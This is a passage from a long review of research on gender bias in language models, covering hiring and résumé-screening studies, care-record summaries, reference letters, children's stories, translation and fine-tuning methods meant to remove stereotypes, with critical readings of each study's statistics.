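Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a model's estimate of a user's expertise. They gave two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B sentences that an expert might write and sentences that a beginner might write, and subtracted the average vector of the second group from that of the first. The result, e, is a direction from beginner to expert. A prompt with internal vector h then gets the score

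Expertise score = (h · e) / length of e

The prompts combined a work question with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." If replacing "woman" with "man" changed the score, that would mean gender affected the estimate. To check that the direction e influences behaviour, the researchers added multiples of it to the models' internal vectors. Larger multiples made answers harder to read, as one might expect in answers for experts. In a separate hiring test, subtracting e cut the share of applicants Gemma 2 9B recommended from 78.4% to 52.7%.

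The study also compared base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the ranking of demographic groups mostly unchanged. The study presents this as evidence that disparities persist through post-training.

The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models provides little evidence about gender, because there was hardly any overall gender difference for training to preserve or remove. The paper lists gender among the attributes that influence the expertise score, but it reports no significant average difference between women and men. In the hiring test, Gemma 2 9B gave white women an average score of 67.22 and white men 67.28. Differences did appear in particular occupations, but they varied between models.

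Vision-language models provide stronger evidence of a hidden association. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on pictures of workers whose faces and other signs of gender were hidden. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing, but all four mostly answered "male" when asked to guess male or female, even for some jobs that women usually do. They called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although women make up 92% of US hairdressers.

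The researchers then compared the models' internal vectors for parts of each picture with a balanced list of male and female words. For each part, they found the 20 closest words, counted each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and took the average. If 15 of the 20 were female, the score would be (15 − 5) / 20, or 0.5. The models process an input in successive steps called layers. Scores for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply towards the last layer. Scores for firefighters and construction workers leaned male throughout.

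Two interventions suggest that the middle layers affect the answer. Removing a gender direction from these layers made "female" answers rarer. Adding a female direction changed "male" answers to "female", but adding a random vector did not. The models had therefore kept associations between jobs and women that often did not appear in their answers. The last layers added a male skew that hid part of the stereotype.

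The researchers tested the base version of only one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It already had the same associations in its middle layers, with a milder fall at the end, so post-training did not create the pattern in this model. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency, though one model is limited evidence for a general claim. The result also may not apply to text, because when the researchers gave the model only the name of a job such as nurse or librarian, the female association grew stronger towards the last layer.

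A model's internal gender associations do not always predict its behaviour. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that mentioning an occupation can change how strongly a language model associates a first name with women or men, but these associations had only a limited correlation with the model's biased predictions of people's occupations.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that training models to avoid sensitive concepts can make them worse at detecting bias. It studied race, using the double meanings of "black" and "white", and proposed a similar test for gender and occupations as future work.

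Post-training increased gender's influence on OLMo 3's decisions about applicants, so it did more than hide a gender association. Wang and colleagues changed an applicant's stated gender from male to female, kept everything else the same, and measured how far this moved the internal vectors of the 32-billion-weight version towards choosing that applicant. Post-training made almost no difference to this effect in the early layers, but it increased the shift towards choosing the woman in the later layers.

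## Hiring, health care and writing tools, 2023 to 2026

Post-training made the models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested slightly more likely to choose a woman over an equally qualified man. Most recent studies of hiring also find that chat models favour women, but some find the reverse, and GPT-3.5 has produced both results. Almost all of these studies take a finished model and change only the gender of the person in the input. This method can show that gender affects the output, but not whether the effect comes from pre-training, because there is no earlier version of the same model to compare it with.

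### Ranking résumés by similarity

A recruiter with thousands of applications can make a shortlist with an embedding model, a language model that turns a whole document into a single vector. The software compares the job description's vector with each résumé's vector and selects the résumés with the highest cosine similarity.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models descended from Mistral 7B. Developers had fine-tuned these models to move the vectors of matching documents closer together and those of unrelated documents further apart. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, added names typical of Black or White women or men to the résumés, and selected the 10% most similar to each job description.

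Across three models and nine occupations, 14 of the 27 gender tests showed a significant advantage for male names, three showed one for female names, and ten showed no significant difference. These advantages did not match the share of men and women in each occupation. For example, female names did better for engineers, although only 15.4% of the US engineers in that category are women. This pattern is closer to a general skew towards men than to a stereotype about particular jobs.

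However, the advantage for men disappears when names are separated by race. Among White names, women were ahead in seven of 27 tests and men in five. Among Black names, women were ahead in 18 and men in four. The cut-off may explain the contradiction. White names did much better than Black names overall, so the top 10% of a mixed pool may contain a different part of each group's ranking than the top 10% of a pool of one race. Whatever the reason, the study is weaker evidence of a bias against women than its main result suggests.

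All three results in favour of women came from one model, GritLM. GritLM and E5, another of the three models, both started from the same version of Mistral, so their different results probably come from fine-tuning. Wilson and Caliskan did not test Mistral itself, so it is unclear what the models inherited from it.

### Scoring applicants one at a time

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions and added a name that signalled gender and race. The table shows average scores relative to those of White men, after adjusting for qualifications.

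| Applicants | Women | Men | Women's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 | 0.682 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

Women's overall advantage was 0.45 points, but it was three times as large among Black applicants as among White ones. A study that used only White names would have found about half the overall effect.

A half-point difference on a 100-point scale can still affect who passes a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

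The researchers later published results for five models in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, adding GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

JobFair, a 2024 benchmark, used real anonymised résumés from health care, finance and construction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten models tested with JobFair were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three.

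Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 of JobFair's résumés into the standard Japanese format and prompted five models in Japanese to score them from 1 to 10. Applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and they scored higher for all four jobs tested (doctor, nurse, finance manager and secretary). Four of the models favoured women significantly, while Llama 3.3 70B did not. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference. If the models associated doctors with men, this did not lower women's scores for that job.

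### Inviting applicants and choosing between them

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made a much larger comparison across generations of models. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created pairs of applicants who differed only in name. Each prompt included one applicant's profile and the employer, job title and location, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. Thirteen models each assessed 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman.

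Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers reveal a preference, so the gap in invitations is

Gap = (pairs in which only the man gets a yes − pairs in which only the woman does) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, the gap is (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the twelve later models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, had no significant gap.

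Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 occupations. Every pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each of the 22 significantly favoured women. The preference disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names and each label stood for men and women equally often.

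The models favoured women in every occupation, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant. The preference tended to be stronger in occupations with more women (a correlation of 0.48), so the models' choices also reflected stereotypes about which jobs suit women.

The order of the CVs affected the models' choices more than gender did. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, although position has nothing to do with merit. An employer who always listed men first could therefore put women at a disadvantage, despite the models' preference for them.

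### Why the hiring studies disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced the biases of its training text, that post-training then reversed them, and that better post-training later brought models closer to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and their evidence for the first step is a single model from 2023. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, and JobFair found the same. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two other résumé studies of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender bias while the other found none.

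Other models from the same period also favoured women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. A change between model generations can't explain the conflicting results for GPT-3.5, though one may have happened at OpenAI or elsewhere.

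The models favoured women when choosing whom to hire, but when Gerszberg and colleagues also prompted them to set a salary, all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less than men. The largest gap was in consulting, where one version of the prompt led Mistral to offer women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries combined, the gap was below 3 cents.

The results also depend on whether a model scores candidates separately or chooses between them. When the 22 models Rozado tested scored the same CVs one at a time, women's advantage was negligible, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Bai and colleagues similarly found with GPT-4 that a preference barely visible in separate judgements can determine the result when the model has to choose.

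*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's as initial evidence of discrimination. In Rozado's paired test, men's selection rate was 76% of women's (43.1 / 56.9). In the test by An and colleagues, with a cut-off score of 80 points, even Black men would pass at about 90% of the rate of Black women. But Rozado's CVs were deliberately similar in quality, and larger differences between real applicants would reduce gender's effect on selection.

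The wording of a job advertisement can reverse which gender a model scores higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six small open models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The models rated how well jobs suited male and female candidates with identical qualifications. Half of the 40 advertisements used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

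| Advertisement | Women | Men | Women's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

The drop from communal to agentic advertisements was significant for women and not for men, but the researchers tested each drop separately, so their results don't establish that the two differ. The job titles also varied with the wording, but the drop for women remained when the researchers hid the titles. If the pattern is real, the same model could appear biased against women in a study of mostly sales jobs and biased in their favour in a study of mostly care jobs.

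Names also affect the results. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about five times as common in web text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, the preference for White applicants became a preference for Black applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had men's or women's names with the same résumés without names. Some models scored both genders' résumés lower than the nameless ones, and others scored both higher, which a comparison of women with men would not show.

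Most of these tests also measure only one way gender can affect a decision, because they give women and men the same résumé. Real résumés differ in wording. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found women more likely to use words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men more likely to use "repaired" and "competed". A model could favour a woman's name on an identical résumé and still undervalue the way many women describe their work, as the classifiers in *Bias in Bios* may have done.

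In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women, and they suspect that post-training is the cause. Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison supports this explanation, but the other hiring studies cannot confirm it. The only evidence in those studies that a stereotype from pre-training survived is the link between Rozado's results and women's share of each occupation, which could have come from any stage of training.

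### Summaries of care records

In health care, the text a model writes about a patient may influence a decision someone makes later. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, studied summaries of social workers' notes about 617 older people in London. He used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped version of each note, and excluded notes that would not make sense for the other gender. Two recent models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and two from 2019, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six lengths.

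He defined a fair system as one that would treat a person the same if only their gender were different. The notes in each pair differed only in the person's gender, so any consistent difference between the summaries came from the models. The table shows how often the two newer models used words about three topics in their summaries.

| Topic | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
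|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of Rickman's measures. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. It also mentioned men's appearance more than women's, contrary to the usual stereotype.

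In one case, Gemma's summary for the man listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Gemma described men as having a "complex medical history" more often, and often wrote that women were managing "despite" their impairments. Of 19 uses of the word "disabled", 18 were about men. Very few summaries contained invented diagnoses, so the differences came mainly from leaving out women's health problems.

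A care manager who read only the summaries might decide that the man needed help sooner. Rickman did not test this, and an in-person assessment could correct the impression. The study also compared finished models from two companies, so it cannot show whether Gemma's bias came from pre-training. Gemma's word choices differed by gender more than those of BART or T5, so newer models are not always better on this task.

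### Medical advice and invented patients

Treatment advice could affect patients more directly. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, a study of nursing care generated by language models, gives the example that staff who see a woman as "demanding" or "overly sensitive" may manage her symptoms differently. A model that learned this pattern could repeat it in a care plan. Rickman also cites research in which models wrote stereotyped descriptions of patients and gave them diagnoses that fit the stereotypes.

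*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared the sex of patients in records invented by seven models with the real distribution for 20 diseases. Records from Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen differed significantly from the real distribution for 18 of the diseases. The exceptions were pre-eclampsia (a complication of pregnancy) and prostate cancer. Two smaller models seemed less biased, but mainly because they produced so many unusable records.

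The number of diseases with a significant difference doesn't show how large the differences are, or whether the models exaggerated real differences between women and men. Errors in invented records also don't prove that the same models would give a woman worse advice.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, found that 15 of 16 studies on gender reported bias. This proportion is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the studies cover very different tasks, from classifying text to writing letters, and Pikuliak suspects that tests that find no bias may go unpublished.

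### Reference letters

A stereotyped reference letter may keep someone from getting a job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which letters written by language models used warmer and less achievement-oriented language for women than for men. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) tested letters written by ChatGPT. According to the 2025 medical review, GPT-3.5 used significantly more agentic words for men and described women in communal language.

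A newer model produced much smaller differences. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, gave GPT-5 in ChatGPT 30 pairs of prompts for letters supporting trainee orthopaedic surgeons. One prompt in each pair named the applicant "Hannah" and the other "Eric". A stereotype about doctors might be especially likely to appear here, because only about 8% of practising orthopaedic surgeons are women. The women's and men's letters did not differ significantly in their share of agentic words (2.11% and 2.15%) or communal words (0.86% and 0.88%).

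The women's letters did contain more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. When the researchers repeated the test with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, those differences disappeared, but the women's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "dependable" and "loyal" (3.27% compared with 2.79%).

Mao and colleagues interpret these differences as subtle bias, but some could be due to chance. Apart from two checks on gendered words, each test compared 30 measures at the 5% significance level, so an average of one or two would be significant even without bias. None of the differences appeared in both tests. But 30 pairs are too few to detect small differences reliably.

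The contrast with GPT-3.5 suggests the problem has shrunk, and GenderBench found very little stereotyped vocabulary in business documents written by more recent models. But the letter studies used different prompts and applicants, so they do not measure the change directly. They also tested only finished models, so they cannot show whether a later model learned weaker associations in pre-training or whether post-training kept those associations out of its letters.

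### Stories about animals

Recent chat models overrepresent women in many biographies and stories about workers, but include almost no female characters when the characters are animals. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of six models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OLMo 3. The models continued short openings in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. The researchers varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 responses.

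In these stories, 57% of the characters had no gender or a neutral one, 41% were male and 2% were female. Of the characters who were male or female, about one in 20 was female. Cats were female most often, at 7%. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its characters male and Gemini 63%. Claude had the highest share of female characters, at 4%.

People also tend to make animals male. The project began with an analysis of 300 popular children's books. Most of the common animals in them were usually male, although cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. When 1,300 people continued similar openings, every kind of animal was more likely to be male. A model could learn this habit from human stories, but the study did not compare the models with their pre-trained versions.

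The contrast with stories about people is clearest for OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made it write more women across occupations, but in the animal stories 85% of its characters were gender-neutral and 12% were male, leaving about 3% female. One important difference is that Gadhia and colleagues' prompts asked for missing details such as a name and gender, whereas a story about a bear can use "it".

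Melanie Walsh, the animal study's senior author, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias when a character's gender is unclear. If so, training may have replaced many male characters with neutral ones without adding female ones. Alternatively, post-training data may contain many requests for fictional people and few for talking animals. Neither study tested these explanations. The contrast shows that an increase in female workers doesn't mean that models favor female characters in general, so developers of children's story apps can't rely on tests of occupations.

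### Translating job titles

Translation can force a system to guess a gender. For example, the Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" does not state the doctor's gender, but an English translation usually needs "he" or "she", although "they" is sometimes possible. Rickman lists machine translation among the areas where researchers have found gender stereotypes.

As in coreference resolution, a moderate preference can become absolute. If a model gave "he" only a slightly higher probability than "she" for doctors, and the software always chose the more likely word, it would call every doctor of unstated gender "he". A reader who doesn't know Turkish can't tell that the pronoun was a guess, whereas someone who asks for a fictional doctor knows that the details are invented.

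The Turkish experiment by Ding and colleagues reveals more about the cause than most studies of applications because it varied the fine-tuning data. For sentences like those in the fine-tuning data, the translations followed that data rather than what the models had learned earlier. A translation app that only prompts a chat model has no fine-tuning of this kind to counter the model's existing associations.

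### Harm in products that people use

All of the results above come from experiments that show what a model does with test inputs. Some use real résumés or care records, but none follows an applicant or patient to an actual decision. VoxDev's summary estimates that the biases in GPT-3.5 could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. These numbers are projections based on the use of such tools for entry-level jobs, not counts of people whom a tool has helped or harmed.

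The best-known hiring case predates today's chat models. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) reports that Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé-screening tool in 2018 after internal audits found gender bias. It also cites a study in which Facebook advertisements for careers in science and technology reached more men than women despite neutral wording, and another that found gender bias in recommendation systems on Chinese job boards. These cases show that automated recruitment can treat women and men differently in practice, but they are not evidence that a stereotype passed from a foundation model into a product.

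A lawsuit against the software company Workday may produce more evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the discrimination happened. Even a finding against Workday might not show whether a pre-trained model, the company's own data or the employers' settings caused the discrimination.

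Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that no external audits for gender or racial bias existed for AI résumé-screening tools, most of which are closed to independent review. They mention one audit done with a company's cooperation, which found no unlawful disparity but relied on assumptions that make its result hard to generalise. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users' names came closer to everyday use because it started from real conversations, but it compared newly generated responses and did not measure what happened to the users.

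Human review may not prevent a biased recommendation from causing harm. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Gender bias could influence recruiters in the same way, but the experiment tested only racial bias.

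## Fine-tuning meant to remove stereotypes, 2020 to 2026

Most fine-tuning teaches a model a task and changes its gender stereotypes only by accident. Since 2020, researchers have also fine-tuned models specifically to remove stereotypes. These efforts usually succeed on the test the researchers were targeting, but few have checked whether the improvement carries over to another task or lasts after another developer fine-tunes the model.

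### Swapping genders in the training text

The most common method is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training sentence with the genders reversed. If the text contains "The doctor took off his coat", the program adds "The doctor took off her coat". If the original text has the first sentence 70 times and the second 30 times, the enlarged text has each 100 times, so a model trained on it does best by giving "his" and "her" the same probability after "The doctor took off". Zhao and colleagues used this method in 2018 to train their coreference system. A variant called counterfactual data substitution swaps the genders in the original sentences instead of adding copies.

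Automatically swapping gendered words can produce odd sentences. In one example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025), "this guy" became "this feminine". Swapping can also make a text false, for example when it changes a man with prostate cancer into a woman.

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, applied substitution to GAP, a collection of 4,454 Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. To measure the effect, they used sentences such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work" and calculated

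Association = log( probability of "mother" with the job visible / probability of "mother" with the job masked )

A negative score means that naming the job makes the word less likely. The table shows average scores for 20 occupations of each kind, classified by their actual share of women in the United States.

| Occupations | Women's words, before | Women's words, after | Men's words, before | Men's words, after |
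|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mostly female | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |

Before fine-tuning, naming a mostly male job typically cut the probability of a word like "mother" to 44% (e^−0.83) of its value when no job was named. After fine-tuning, naming such a job raised the probability slightly. BERT still associated mostly female jobs with women, but less strongly. It also associated balanced occupations more strongly with female words than with male words, which Bartl and colleagues think may reflect a small surplus of female words in the gender-swapped text.

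The study did not fine-tune a second copy of BERT on the unswapped passages, which might have had some of the same effect because GAP already mentions women and men about equally often. The measure also failed in German, where job titles usually show gender ("Feuerwehrfrau" is a female firefighter). Women's words scored about 2.1 and men's about 1.4 in all three groups of occupations, a difference that reflects grammar rather than stereotypes.

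In 2021, De Vassimon Manela and colleagues made the missing comparison by fine-tuning two copies of BERT to predict pronouns. They trained one on OntoNotes, the mostly male dataset that Zhao and colleagues had used, and the other on OntoNotes plus a gender-swapped version. The table gives each copy's stereotype and skew on WinoBias, in percentage points.

| Version | Stereotype | Skew |
|---|---|---|
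| BERT | 17.3 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the original text | 7.9 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuned on original and swapped text | 0.1 | 49.8 |

The second row shows that ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally more than halved the stereotype and increased the skew towards men. Adding the swapped text almost eliminated the stereotype, but the skew was still larger than in the original BERT, even though the training data now contained "he" and "she" equally often. The paper states the opposite, that the skew vanished and the stereotype grew, because its results table reverses these two columns for the fine-tuned versions. The figures above follow from the paper's own F1 scores and formulas.

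Training on the swapped text also did not remove every gender stereotype. The researchers replaced all the occupations in WinoBias with "person" and sorted the sentences by whether they portrayed that person as competent. The model trained on swapped text chose a female pronoun in 28% of the sentences about incompetent people and 14% of those about competent ones, while the original BERT chose one in about 16% of each. The people who labeled the sentences agreed only moderately, but the result suggests that a model can lose its stereotypes about jobs and still associate gender with ability.

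### From 1.27 to 0.08

Hossain and colleagues resumed pre-training instead of training on a task. They collected about 3,200 news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, added a swapped copy of each, and had BERT predict missing words in them. Their score is

Bias = average over occupations of | average over sentences of log₂( P("he") / P("she") ) |

The measure uses 51 test sentences, such as "[...] dreams of being a good engineer". A score of 0 means that the two pronouns are equally likely for every job, so the measure would detect both stereotype and skew. BERT-base's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. The more likely pronoun was typically 2.4 times as likely as the other before fine-tuning, and 1.06 times as likely afterwards. In a separate run for "his" and "her", the score fell from 2.51 to 0.36.

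The drop is large, but the test was easy. It covered the same 60 occupations that the researchers had used to choose the training sentences, so the result doesn't show what happened to other jobs. The test sentences are also all similar statements about a person's ambitions or abilities, and the researchers didn't compare the result with further training on unswapped news.

A company may prefer a model that doesn't guess a doctor's gender. Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, replaced gendered pronouns with "they" in medical abstracts from 1965 to 1980. They used a larger language model to identify whom each pronoun referred to, and changed only those that referred to a person identified by occupation. They left patients' pronouns alone because a patient's sex can matter medically.

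A BERT model trained on 379,000 abstracts, of which only 1,400 had been edited, predicted "they", "them" or "theirs" in 70% of test sentences, compared with 4% for one trained on the original abstracts. Editing a small share of the text can therefore have a large effect if that share links pronouns to jobs. But the test had only 50 sentences, all about the five occupations that appeared most often in the edited abstracts (physician, surgeon, doctor, practitioner and nurse), and the model did better on the more frequent ones.

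### Good examples or better and worse pairs

Developers can train a text-generating model with supervised fine-tuning on good answers or preference training on pairs of answers. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using LoRA for both. The aim was for the model to describe workers with at least one agentic word, such as "confident", and one communal word, such as "caring". Stereotypes associate agentic words with men and communal words with women.

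The supervised version was trained on 750 balanced sentences that a program had built from 18 templates. The other version was trained on 750 sentence pairs using DPO, the preference method also used for OLMo 3. In each pair, the preferred sentence had both kinds of word and the rejected one did not. When completing openings such as "The doctor was", the supervised version included both kinds of word 99.87% of the time, and the preference-trained version did so about 4.5% of the time. Two-thirds of the preference-trained version's sentences contained none of the 20 listed words.

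Mahesh goes too far in concluding that preference training cannot teach a model to combine two requirements, on the grounds that a pair shows only that one answer is better than another. In the ideal case, preference training multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of answer. If a model initially wrote a balanced sentence once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure), multiplying the odds by 45 would raise this only to 4.3%, so balanced sentences would still be rare even though the training had worked as intended. Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first, which gives preference training a better starting point. The preference-trained version also had a learning rate a quarter as high, so it may have learned less.

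The experiment also didn't compare descriptions of women with descriptions of men. A model could pass this test and still write every nurse as a woman. The test counts the same 20 words that appeared in the supervised training sentences, so a high score partly shows that the model learned to use those words.

Two other methods in the study had obvious drawbacks. One forced GPT-2 Large to include both agentic and communal words. It succeeded every time but used only 13 of the 100 possible word pairs, while the supervised model used all 100. The other repeatedly removed gender from Llama's internal vectors, much as Bolukbasi's method does for word vectors. This made the descriptions bland rather than balancing the two kinds of word, since about 95% of the resulting sentences contained no agentic or communal word from the lists.

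### A bias that was barely there

Herbert and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a chat model, Mistral 7B, on gender-swapped examples. The model read a caption describing a person in a photograph and chose which of 26 emotions the person might feel. The researchers trained it on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with the same correct emotions, and tested it on 1,000 other captions.

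Before fine-tuning, the model's answers for women and men differed significantly for one emotion, pleasure. After fine-tuning, they did not differ significantly for any emotion. None of the prompts that the researchers tried improved on the original result. Answers differed for one emotion when the prompt told the model to disregard gender bias, one when it asked for reasoning, and five when it included worked examples.

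This is weak support for the study's conclusion that only training reduces bias meaningfully, because 26 tests at the 5% significance level produce about one false positive on average even without bias. The original model therefore had little measurable bias to remove. The increase to five with worked examples is better evidence that a prompt can increase bias.

In another of the study's experiments, the researchers trained one version of the model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. Their answers differed significantly for 14 of the 26 emotions. The version trained on captions about women chose "suffering" 79 times, compared with 20 for the other version, and "disquietment" 76 times, compared with 188. Some of the difference may come from the particular photographs in each set, since the two sets were not the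 same captions with the genders swapped. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred unbalanced examples could still introduce a new gender pattern without noticing.

### New tests and garbled wording

A model that has learned to avoid stereotypes should also avoid them on a test it was not trained on. Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on one of two stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and tested them on the other. Training GPT-3.5 on CrowS-Pairs reduced the share of StereoSet gender questions for which it chose the stereotyped answer from 48% to 41%, a much smaller improvement than for race (from 41% to 12%).

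In the other direction, training on StereoSet raised the share of stereotyped answers to CrowS-Pairs' gender questions from 21% to 43%. For gender, these results do not support the study's claim that the models' adaptability is promising. The training sets had only 8 or 20 examples for each kind of bias, so a larger set might transfer better.

Changing the wording of a prompt can also bring out a stereotype. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added typical English learners' mistakes to bias tests: wrong prepositions, missing articles, wrong verb forms and misspellings. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", a version of Mistral with 24 billion weights correctly identified "him" as the housekeeper in all ten attempts. When the sentence contained errors, it chose the carpenter in eight of ten attempts,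 and one of its explanations was that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman.

The same thing happened across five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, errors in 30% of the words reduced accuracy on WinoBias from 89.0% to 84.9% when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, and from 59.8% to 50.5% when it did not. The models seem to rely more on stereotypes when errors make a sentence harder to process.

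The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a similar pronoun-free reasoning task, in which the model fills a gap with one of two people or things. They removed every example with a gendered word or a WinoBias occupation, so the training could not directly correct the stereotype. They trained one version on clean prompts and another on prompts with errors, using the same answers for both. The table shows gender bias before and after they added errors to the test. The second test, BBQ, contains questions without enough information to answer them, and the researchers removed the "unknown" option.

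| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | WinoBias, clean | WinoBias, 30% errors | BBQ, clean | BBQ, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.2 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuned on clean prompts | 27.4 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Fine-tuned on prompts with errors | 28.6 | 31.6 | 23.0 | 19.0 |

Fine-tuning on clean prompts slightly lowered both bias scores on clean tests, but the scores still rose when the tests contained errors. Fine-tuning on prompts with errors helped, although the resulting model started with more bias on the clean BBQ questions. On WinoBias, its bias rose significantly less than that of the model trained on clean prompts, but not significantly less than that of the original model.

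The study shows that developers who test only with well-written English may underestimate the bias that many users encounter. The writing errors were artificial, though, and at 30% they were more frequent than the 10% to 20% typical of collections of learners' writing. Neither version had been trained to remove stereotypes, so the study doesn't show whether a debiased model would become biased again in the same way.

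### Later fine-tuning by someone else

A developer who removes a stereotype before releasing a model cannot control what others do with the model. In earlier experiments, debiasing a model before its final fine-tuning only slightly reduced gender gaps in biographies, and Orgad and colleagues found that much of a bias could return when they retrained just the last layer.

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned their debiased models on film reviews, but measured only how accurately the models classified the reviews. The "he" and "she" training did not harm BERT-base's accuracy, which went from 92.32% to 92.39%. They did not check whether the bias score was still 0.08 after fine-tuning on the reviews. They also could have swapped the gendered words in the reviews to test whether the classifier treated male and female versions alike, but did not.

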